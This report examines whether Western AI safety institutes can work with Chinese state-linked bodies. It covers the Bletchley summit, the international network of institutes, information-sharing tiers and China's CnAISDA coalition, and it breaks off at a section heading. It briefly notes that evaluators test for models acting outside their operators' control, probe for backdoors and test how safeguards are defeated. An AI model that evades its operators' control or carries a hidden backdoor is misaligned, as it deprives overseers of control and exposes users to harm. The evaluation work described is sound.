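# Can AI safety institutes work productively with Chinese state-linked bodies?

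## AI safety institutes and the Chinese party-state

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in autumn 2023, and the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada followed. The institutes mostly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the risk that these models might break into computer networks, act outside their operators' control or help someone build a biological weapon. China builds models not far behind that frontier. Its counterpart to the institutes is CnAISDA, a coalition of Chinese institutions that dates from February 2025. The coalition's members answer to the Communist Party-run state, some closely and some loosely. Governments and researchers disagree about whether the institutes should work with such bodies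 and what either side could gain.

### What an institute can and cannot do

*Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, a November 2024 overview by Elmgren and Guest, stresses how much the institutes vary. Some do research and others mostly recommend guidelines, while the EU's AI Office is a regulator that does almost no research. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a longer study by the same researchers for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sorts the work of the British and American institutes into technical research, standards and international cooperation.

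The technical research includes evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute's report on a Chinese model, gives examples. In one test, the model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. In another, the testers give the model 30 openly malicious requests and count how often it complies.

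For closed American models, testing before release depends on the developer's consent. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The institute cannot stop a release. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security calls for a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November would make review by the National Security Agency compulsory.

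An institute that needs developers' permission to test their models cannot let a Chinese partner examine the inside of an American model, and it cannot commit OpenAI or Anthropic to a practice that its staff agreed to in Beijing. It can offer only its methods, test questions and findings.

### The turn to security in 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute will now focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It will have a misuse team working with the Home Office and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change. Critics at the AI Now Institute,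 in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, interpreted the defence partnership as a move towards the national security apparatus using frontier AI. Ten days after the Munich announcement, a minister promised in a statement that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" and share the research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The American change went further. In a statement dated 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still inside the standards agency NIST (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Its tasks include assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems", looking for backdoors in adversaries' models, and helping to ensure American dominance of international AI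 standards. A slide deck from NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI, including tracking strategic competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries.

The name has since changed again. An executive order of 29 September 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now CAISSI, and its new home page is NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The tests of Chinese models that it published earlier in 2026 carry the older name.

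The American institute is also struggling. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research on models. It still issues guidance, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the voluntary practices for incidents in AI training that it helped write in October. Two former officials told AP, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report to it informally. A Chinese body that approached the American institute today would find an acting director and a brief that treats China as an adversary, while the British institute's brief leaves more room for cooperation.

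### How the party-state reaches a laboratory

In China's party-state, the Communist Party directs state bodies and can direct universities and firms. Under the Higher Education Law, the president of a public university works under the leadership of the university's party committee. The party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more party members work, including in private companies, and the Company Law requires companies to provide for its activities. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A scientist at a Shanghai laboratory may never be asked to help the security services, but would have little legal ground for refusing.

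A state-linked body is one that a government owns, funds, supervises or uses as its representative. Nearly every Chinese organisation worth talking to about AI safety fits that definition, so it is more useful to know how close each one is to the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the online censorship office, is among the closest. It also writes AI rules and runs an algorithm registry that Elmgren and Guest compare to a licensing regime. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, tests models and has a leading role in the main industry alliance. Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are research institutes with government backing, and Tsinghua University houses an institute for AI governance. Companies such as Z.ai have looser ties to the state. Tsinghua researchers founded Z.ai,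 which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

The bodies closest to the party's core can ensure that promises are kept, but frank technical conversations with them are also the riskiest for a foreign institute. Elmgren and Guest judge the censorship office influential but much less suited to international engagement. A Tsinghua professor is easy to meet but cannot bind a ministry. Some bodies further from the party's core still have close military links, including Peng Cheng Lab, whose director has written about the risks of advanced AI.

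In March 2025 the US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, added the Beijing Academy to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to the foreign organisations on this list. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that a listing does not forbid non-commercial contact. But it is unclear exactly which contact is allowed on a technical subject like AI, so cautious people stay away.

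### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for what English splits into safety and security. English speakers in the field tend to use "safety" for a system that does no unintended harm and "security" for one that nobody can attack or abuse. *Anquan* covers both, and in official usage it extends to political security, which means above all the security of the party's rule. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of a model that helps terrorists, or of a chatbot that will discuss the Tiananmen killings of 1989. (A Chinese translator can also use the same word for the old and the new name of the British institute, in which case the change of February 2025 disappears.)

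Some Chinese AI tests cover both safety and political control. A technical standard for generative AI from TC260, a committee of China's national standards body, includes checks for bias and privacy violations alongside political controls on what a model writes. IAPS found that an early draft also mentioned biological weapons and deception by AI as long-term risks, but that the first draft of the more authoritative national standard based on it left them out. CAICT's testing platform scores models on gender bias, violent content, and "public order and morality".

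Two delegations could therefore sign the same text on AI safety testing and then do different things, one of them partly censorship. Naming the specific hazard would avoid this. The question of whether a model can help a non-expert make a bioweapon means much the same in both languages, and Elmgren and Guest use it as their example of what a Western institute might discuss with CAICT or Shanghai AI Lab.

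### Who is in the room

Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. In Track 1, officials talk to officials. Track 2 involves only experts from outside government, such as academics, retired officials and company scientists. Track 1.5 mixes the two groups, often with the officials attending in a private capacity. Track 1 can produce commitments, but it tends to stop when relations sour. People speak more freely in Track 2, largely because it commits nobody.

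The distinction between Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2 is hard to apply to China. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, has signed several statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series, but according to AI Frontiers he is also a key adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Foreign participants value such people because they may pass on what they hear to senior officials, which also makes a meeting with them more than a private academic exchange. In October 2024, staff from the British institute met the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a new local body led by the academic Zeng Yi, in a meeting that could equally be classed as Track 1 or Track 1.5.

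### How far behind Chinese models are

Published estimates of the gap between leading Chinese and American models in 2026 range from two to nine months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. CAISI used a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. The chance of success depends on the difference between the two, so results from many tests can be combined into one score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which on CAISI's scale means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of about two months.

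CAISI has an institutional interest in an American lead, but it fixed its list of tests before it saw the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. The two models scored 97% and 100% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, but 44% and 78% on CAISI's unpublished software test.

In July CAISI found a smaller gap for GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June: about six months overall and about four in cyber capabilities. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of a single benchmark, on which a newer DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at up to nine months, with the best Chinese model scoring 47 on a broad index and the best American one 65. A few points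 on one test can represent many months of work, as the mathematics scores above show, so the broader measures deserve more trust. They suggest a gap of roughly six to nine months, which has probably widened since the summer as Washington tightened access to rented chips and American firms guarded their models better.

### The disagreement

The case for contact rests on the fact that many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models that CAISI tested, and a user who runs it on private machines can remove whatever safeguards it has. No government can recall it. A British or American institute can test such a model without permission, but only after publication, when the results can no longer affect the release. Only the developer and the Chinese state can act earlier. On this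 view, an institute that refuses to talk to them gives up its one chance to influence a risk that its own citizens will bear. Chinese models trail American ones by six to nine months, so capabilities that alarm testers in an American model today will probably be free to download within a year.

Opponents reply that knowledge about dangerous capabilities is dangerous to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen reveals much of what the maker needs to know, and a good test of hacking skill can be used to train a model to hack. The tests would go to a state whose military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and offence, as Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026. Suspicion is already high. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies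 accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation, meaning training their models on the outputs of American ones. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny the practice.

Another worry is that a seat beside the British institute gives legitimacy to a body whose government uses the vocabulary of AI safety, and some of the same tests, to censor. Chinese promises are also hard to check. AI Frontiers observed in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul summit's safety commitments had fulfilled them. Companies elsewhere also complied unevenly, but when the American institute went quiet, reporters and members of Congress asked why. Outsiders have far fewer ways to learn that a Chinese laboratory has dropped a test.

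Productive cooperation depends largely on whether some knowledge can make models safer without making them, or their users, more dangerous. Such knowledge clearly exists. Shanghai AI Lab ran its 2025 tests for frontier risks with Inspect, evaluation software that the British institute publishes for anyone to use, with no obvious loss to Britain. Sceptics would not have expected a Chinese laboratory to adopt a Western method, but it did so without any negotiation, so supporters of cooperation still need to show what meetings add.

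### Four questions for each case

General arguments will not settle whether AI safety institutes can work productively with Chinese state-linked bodies, but there have been enough contacts between them to examine. Four questions apply to each contact.

1. What did each side learn that it could not have found in a published paper? A visit that yields only what was already on a website has cost time and bought nothing.
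2. Did anyone change practice? A new test, a delayed release or a rewritten standard counts. A joint statement does not, unless something followed from it.
3. What did each side give away? The cost may be technical knowledge or access to people and models. It may also be standing, which is harder to measure and easy to exaggerate.
4. Did the contact survive a quarrel, such as a sanctions listing, a spying scandal or a change of government? Survival has to be read together with the other answers, since an annual forum at which nobody says anything new can outlast almost any crisis.

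## From Bletchley Park to a network without China

In September 2023 the British government invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, planned for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. It did so despite having accused Chinese intelligence of employing a researcher in Parliament, as Heren reported in *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* (2023). China attended and signed the summit's general declaration but not the agreement on testing models. A year later the AI safety institutes formed a network that did not include China.

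### The argument over the invitation

Liz Truss, Rishi Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him a week before the summit and asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. She also pointed to the 2020 order to remove Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks, and thought the same concerns should have ruled out inviting China. Oliver Dowden, who gave that order as digital secretary, was deputy prime minister in Sunak's government by 2023.

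The Huawei comparison is weaker than it looks, because a vice minister's two-day visit doesn't create the years of dependency that equipment in a phone network does. Truss's remark about state control is harder to answer, since a sincere Chinese call for AI *anquan* may still be partly a call for censorship.

Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power, as Henshall reported in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023). He was not sure this would work. Beijing had accepted its invitation, but a week before the summit he could not promise that its officials would attend, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*.

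### What China signed and what it did not

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, to the Bletchley Park summit. He shared the opening stage with Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could pose substantial risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also called for evaluation metrics, safety testing tools and more expertise inside government, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. By signing, China endorsed in general terms the kind of work the new British and American institutes were about to take on.

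In his speech, Wu defended the open release of AI models and insisted that all nations had the right to develop and use the technology. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, whom Henshall interviewed, interpreted the remark about rights as a complaint about American limits on chip exports, which Washington had tightened two weeks earlier. The Chinese delegation also promoted its Global AI Governance Initiative, launched on 18 October, according to Belt and Road Portal's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

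On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and leading technology companies signed a separate agreement on testing the next generation of models. Pinsent Masons lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China did not sign, and Inquirer's *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* reported that it was not present that day. The Chinese science ministry contradicted that report on 3 November, announcing that Wu had attended the ministerial meeting, and *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) also places Wu in the closed meetings. According to The Japan Times (2023), Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants, had left it out of the group photograph, and declined to explain why.

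Eight of the ten countries in the testing agreement later joined the Network themselves, and Germany and Italy take part through the EU. The division between countries that test together and those that only talk therefore predates the Network by a year.

Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, makes the case that the Bletchley summit had an effect in China. Chinese leaders have repeatedly praised the summit, and Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi have called for measures to prevent humans losing control of AI. A 2024 decision of the party's leadership, the Third Plenum, linked AI safety mechanisms to national security. All this came after Bletchley, but that does not show that Bletchley caused it. Several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-authored a call for tighter regulation of advanced AI the week before the summit.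 Drexel suspected that officials had approved it beforehand, and he thought that talking about safety might simply buy China time. The evidence is consistent with both Singer's account and Drexel's. Britain gave up little by including China, since it offered China a platform but kept the testing agreement among its partners.

### British contact since the summit

Singer wrote for the October 2024 visit to Beijing by David Lammy, then foreign secretary. He recommended discussing preparations for an AI emergency, agreed conditions under which nobody should go ahead with a dangerous model, and research into verification. He wanted Britain to avoid discussing content rules, because Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect socialist values, and to check any technical exchange for knowledge that could improve Chinese models. He added that Britain could already assess technical risks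 by itself. His advice is awkward for the British institute, because the expertise he wants Britain to be careful about sharing is a large part of what makes Britain worth talking to.

Institute staff met Zeng Yi's Beijing institute that same month, but later contacts ran mainly through diplomats and ministries. On 14 January 2025, a delegation led by Chris Jones of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had lunch with researchers and officials at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, whose dean is Xue Lan (I-AIIG, 2025). Jones, by then a Foreign Office director, returned to Beijing on 20 May to co-chair the first dialogue on AI between the two governments with Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department.

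The newsletter AI Safety in China (2025), from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, gives the fullest account of that meeting. China brought officials from its planning, science and industry ministries and from the Cyberspace Administration, the online censorship office. Britain brought officials from DSIT, the Cabinet Office, the business department and its embassy. DSIT is the British institute's parent department, but the newsletter does not mention the institute. According to the Chinese summary, both sides supported the "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI, help for developing countries through the United Nations, and further exchanges. Concordia thought that frontier risks might have come up but could not confirm it, partly because Britain had not yet published a summary. Britain let China describe the meeting first, in the terms that China prefers, which was a small concession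 of standing that Britain could easily have avoided.

The dialogue then went through a period of poor relations. In November 2025 Britain's security minister told Parliament about a campaign against the "proxy cover companies", organisations and individuals that foreign states use for espionage, and referred to China's "low threshold for information gathering" (Westminster Brief, *China Espionage*). This matters for AI safety contacts too, because if Chinese agencies collect even minor details, a British tester gives them information just by mentioning over lunch which risks the institute is working on.

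Two months later Prime Minister Keir Starmer went to Beijing. President Xi Jinping urged more cooperation in several fields, including AI, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The visit produced 12 intergovernmental documents, a lower tariff on whisky and the return of a high-level security dialogue, but *Starmer's visit yields positive outcomes* (Zhang, 2026) does not list AI among the outcomes. On 20 May 2026, exactly a year after the first dialogue, Sun and Jones chaired another in Beijing and agreed to deepen cooperation on AI governance, according to *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (MLex, 2026).

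The channel has survived a spying row, which is more than many expected in 2023, but it is harder to find a test, a standard or a release that it has changed. British ministers describe the institute's own partnerships differently, as work with allies. In the House of Lords in 2026, a minister spoke of the institute "working with allies to share expertise" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). When the institute signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart, AI minister Kanishka Narayan praised "trusted partners" in a UK government statement. Scientific cooperation with China is more comfortable in climate research. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, planned to visit a decarbonisation institute and a carbon capture centre on his China trip, according to Times Higher Education's *Vallance targets ‘mutually beneficial’ research with China trip*.

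On open models, the British government now sounds rather like Wu did at Bletchley. In response to a December 2025 parliamentary question about how the growing availability of Chinese open-source AI might affect Britain, Narayan said that the government was monitoring developments and that opening up models lets more developers experiment with them (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

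### Ten members

Raimondo launched the institutes' Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement in Seoul, but neither was on the final list Washington announced, and Kenya had the last spot, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

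*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) attributes China's absence from the network to worries among existing members, above all the United States, about how China might misuse AI. This explanation is more plausible than a lack of technical strength. CSIS, a Washington think tank, found in 2024 that the British institute had about £50 million a year, most of the others had around $10 million, and established institutes employed 20 to 30 people. Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up an institute at all. China had no official institute either, but it had laboratories building models near the frontier and several bodies that tested them.

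CSIS recommended opening the Network to other countries that could show a minimum level of expertise, but warned that a larger group would be slower and find it harder to agree. China would pass such a test more easily than some of the founders, so opponents of Chinese membership would have had to state their political objection openly. CSIS also gave "U.S. leadership" in AI governance as a reason for the Network, and Chinese membership would complicate that aim.

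Adan and colleagues report that before the San Francisco meeting Raimondo hinted that she would invite Chinese scientists, which is far less than proposing to admit China. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, China's involvement "remained uncertain" in both the meetings and the joint testing exercises that the institutes began to run.

The Network had no written rules for admitting members. Adan and colleagues thought it resembled a gathering more than an organisation, and CSIS described its default method as consensus or opt-in participation. Because the Network did not vote, one determined member could probably keep China out. The member most likely to do so has since become more explicit about its reasons.

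In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS research conference. They dropped "safety" from the group's title, made the measurement and evaluation of advanced AI its stated purpose, and made Britain its coordinator. Adam Beaumont, interim director of the British institute, argued that because companies develop and deploy AI globally, "our approach to evaluating them has to be global too" (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Two months later the US agency NIST gave a different account, saying that CAISI takes part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" (*International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026).

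A coordinator that wants evaluation to be global could set an agenda with room for Chinese scientists, but it would struggle to get them admitted while the American member sees the Network as a way to limit China's influence. The Network's narrower purpose of measurement might still help in the long run, because "measurement" is easier than "safety" to translate into Chinese without bringing in political security.

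### What anyone can read

The Network publishes much of what it agrees on, and Chinese laboratories can read it. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the eight areas of consensus that the Network listed after San Diego. The Network agreed that testers should decide what an evaluation is for before they design it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The remaining points concern quality checks, statistical uncertainty, realistic test conditions and differences between languages.

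Several of these are ordinary good scientific practice, but the advice on performance is more specific. To find the worst that a model could do, a tester must practise capability elicitation, which means trying different prompts, tools and settings until the model performs as well as it can. A tester studying how the model behaves for ordinary customers should instead use the settings those customers would have. The two methods can produce very different scores for the same model, so a report that does not name its method is close to useless for comparison.

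The Network completed its first full guidance document in time for its 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it takes outside evaluators through four stages:

1. Define the aim and choose suitable benchmarks.
2. Make results comparable, by controlling how the model generates its answers and how the evaluators score them.
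3. Repeat and improve the elicitation until it measures performance relevant to the aim.
4. Run the tests, keep proper logs and deal with common bugs.

Comparable results matter most to institutes that want to test jointly. Suppose two laboratories put the same questions to the same model, but one lets it reason at length before answering and the other cuts it off early, or one gives partial credit and the other does not. Their scores will differ although the model is identical. Unless both have recorded these choices, neither can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from the laboratories' methods. A safeguard that works in English may also fail in another language, and the members have agreed that evaluators should check for this. A Chinese partner could help here, because testers who work in Mandarin every day are well placed to judge whether a Mandarin answer is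 harmful.

The Network does not publish everything. In San Diego its members left open how much evaluators should reveal, because a full account of a test can help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. The Canadian institute has since argued for as much transparency as possible combined with "selective disclosure". It proposes that evaluators describe their aims and methods but withhold data from tests on weapons or hacking, and what they know about defeating a model's safeguards. Apart from the risk of misuse, the institute is concerned that developers may train on published test questions, deliberately or not, and that the scores would then mean little.

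Exclusion therefore harms China less than it might seem to. Chinese laboratories lose access to the unpublished data and informal conversation, and have no say in what the guidance contains, but they can still use the guidance itself. Exclusion also means that the Network cannot claim China has agreed to any of the guidance.

### Membership, or something less

Adan and colleagues propose three levels of membership. Core members would vote, lead working groups and have access to everything the Network shares. Associates would join working groups, see selected material and watch decisions without voting. Observers, which could be institutions or individuals, would contribute to particular projects but have no formal part in decisions.

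The argument for full Chinese membership is that methods the developers of GLM and DeepSeek had helped to write would have a better chance of reaching models downloaded worldwide. But full members would see all the shared material, and the researchers would expect them to have strong cybersecurity and to help run the Network. China's government would also gain a vote on the agenda of bodies whose ministers accuse it of spying. Adan and colleagues do not recommend this option, and it is hard to imagine any current member doing so.

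They do consider associate status for China, and they compare it with Bletchley, where Chinese officials attended some meetings and not others. Members could work with China where interests coincide without having to do so on questions such as human rights. But a government would still hold the seat, and Beijing could present it as recognition, as it did with its place in the Bletchley ministerial meeting, while contributing little. Drexel reported that American diplomats commonly complain that China treats shared problems such as climate and space debris as bargaining chips in its wider rivalry with Washington. If they are right, China might attend as an associate only while relations were good.

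An observer's seat for a technical institution would have more practical value. Among Chinese bodies, IAPS matched CAICT to evaluations, TC260 to standards and Shanghai AI Lab to technical research. The seat could be in a working group with one task and a fixed end, so an arrangement that went badly would end with the project. Adan and colleagues think such groups are especially suitable for Chinese research institutions.

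The difficulty is choosing the observer. CAICT is part of a ministry, so inviting it comes close to inviting the government. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was also on IAPS's list, but it is now on the Entity List, so an American institute could hardly sponsor it. Since Adan and colleagues wrote, China has also put forward CnAISDA, a coalition that describes itself as representing the country in dialogue with foreign institutes. Inviting only Shanghai AI Lab would pass over the body that Beijing prefers, and the laboratory might not feel free to accept.

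Inviting named experts avoids some of this. Adan and colleagues suggest Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who have technical backgrounds, and Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, who work on policy. Inviting them does not imply recognizing any institution, but they cannot provide a laboratory's unpublished results or commit it to a test. Members should still assume that Beijing would hear what they said in front of a government adviser like Xue.

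Of these options, an institutional observer with a single project seems to balance usefulness and risk best, provided that Beijing lets the right institution come. Inviting named experts would be a sensible way to begin. Both options depend on what the other members would be willing to say with a Chinese participant in the room.

### What an institute could tell a Chinese observer

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, proposes asking two questions about each piece of information: could it contain a company's secrets, and could it advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked? If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. If either is unclear, they should decide case by case. If either is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might still share it with a trusted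 ally.

This produces three tiers. Thurnherr designed them for the current Network, so the right-hand column below extends her reasoning to a Chinese observer.

| Tier | What it contains | With a Chinese observer present |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons from running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | Share, since most of it is public or could be |
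| "Gray area" | Unfinished research; detailed test methods; capability forecasts; results for released models, including those from tests before release | Withhold by default, with exceptions for some results on open-weight models |
| "High trust" | Test results before a model's release; access to unreleased models; model weights and trade secrets; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Withhold |

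Including a Chinese state-linked body mainly changes how an institute assesses the risk of leaks. Among the ten members, a leak is an accident, and an institute can weigh its probability against the benefit of sharing. When a Chinese state-linked body takes part, the institute has to assume that the Chinese state will receive the information, so it only has to judge how much harm that would do. This rules out sharing much of the material in the grey area, starting with detailed test methods. Thurnherr adds that even bare results can help a rival by pointing to lines of research it had not considered.

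Results on Chinese open-weight models are a reasonable exception. The models are already public and their developers can run their own tests, so a British finding that the safeguards fail on certain kinds of request shows developers what to fix. The institute could report the weakness and withhold the exact prompts.

China can already download most of the top tier, so an observer would gain very little from access to the testing software. Observing would be more useful for standards and definitions, which are worth more when more people adopt them. Thurnherr gives the example of defining an AI incident, which means deciding how much damage must occur and what it means for an AI system to have caused it. China can read the Network's definition but may not use it. If the two sides count different events as incidents, a warning from one may mean nothing to the other. A working group on incident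 definitions would be a better first project for a Chinese observer than a joint evaluation, because it would expose no models or dangerous tests. It would also give later proposals for shared tests more to build on.

Even so, an observer could do harm without learning any secrets. Thurnherr warns, as do Adan and colleagues, that AI companies may cooperate less with an institute if they expect their information to reach others. An American developer might share less once it learned that a Chinese laboratory attended Network meetings, however strict the rules on access to information. The members would need to consult the companies before offering anyone a seat.

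## China's counterpart body, CnAISDA

CnAISDA, Beijing's preferred coalition for talks with foreign institutes, has its address and telephone number at Tsinghua University. In October 2025 it still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers. An institute that accepts CnAISDA as a partner will in practice meet a few well-connected professors and CnAISDA's eight member organisations.

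The most thorough account of the coalition is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025). It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. The study came out four months after the launch, so it describes a very young organisation. Parts of the coalition's history are hard for an outsider to check because its founders had worked mostly out of public view.

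### Several candidates and one coalition

The idea of a Chinese institute surfaced in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), where several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The following month, the Chinese Communist Party's Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system, and organisations in Beijing and Shanghai began to compete to become China's institute. Websites appeared that claimed to represent it. In September Zeng Yi, who led the new Beijing institute, showed the United Nations a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", almost exactly the Chinese name CnAISDA later took.

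Singer and colleagues think a coalition suited the government because officials did not have to choose one institution over the others. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, says the coalition formed because Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on AI safety and the government had not decided what it wanted. The two explanations are compatible. Zeng's institute is not a member, although CnAISDA's website lists Zeng as an expert from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

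It is also unclear why China took so long to announce an institute. DigiChina records speculation that officials feared they would be embarrassed if they announced one and were then not invited to the Network. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the Network as an American effort to standardise model testing within the West and leave China out. Some Chinese experts worried that China would respond by building rival standards.

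### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA introduced itself on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the meeting. He described the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent the Chinese side in talks with the other institutes. *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, says that more than 60 experts took part. The foreign organisations it lists are universities, think tanks and an industry body, with no AI safety institute among them.

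The founders presented a six-point initiative, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in both languages. They proposed making the United Nations the central platform for governing AI, with the safety institutes discussing common risks and sharing good practice. They also called for scientific agreement on red lines, more spending on safety research, help for developing countries, and a global ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models".

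That passage is hard to reconcile with what Fu Ying wrote in the *South China Morning Post* the same week. Fu, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and the association's main public advocate, defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who has warned about releasing powerful ones. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their openness helps people find problems. Nobody can curb a model's operation once its weights are public, so the two positions are compatible only if somebody tests the model before release and has the power to hold it back. The initiative does not propose giving anyone that power.

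The English and Chinese versions also differ. The proposal in English is to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause catastrophe, while in Chinese it is only to give early warning about such systems. Testers can measure a threshold and governments can meet or miss it, so an institute drafting a joint document with CnAISDA would need to check both versions. The body's name also puts safety before development in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders wanted to stress safety abroad and development at home.

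### The members

Eight institutions belong to the coalition. They have little in common except an interest in AI and some dependence on the state.

| Member | What it is | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Public university in Beijing | The association's base, with research on both AI policy and technical safety |
| Peking University | Public university in Beijing | Academic research |
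| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Zeng Yi's work on AI ethics and safety |
| BAAI | Government-backed research centre in Beijing | Model tests and a major annual conference |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed laboratory | Builds large models and tests them |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute in Shanghai | Helped organise the Paris launch |
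| CAICT | Think tank inside the industry ministry | Model tests, standards and voluntary company commitments |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research and services body under the industry ministry | Industrial policy and support for industry associations |

Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member of CnAISDA because it had played only a small part in international AI discussions. CCID coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the national semiconductor association, and may be there to give CnAISDA the same administrative support it gives them. It could also be there to represent industrial development among members that mostly discuss safety.

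### Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan

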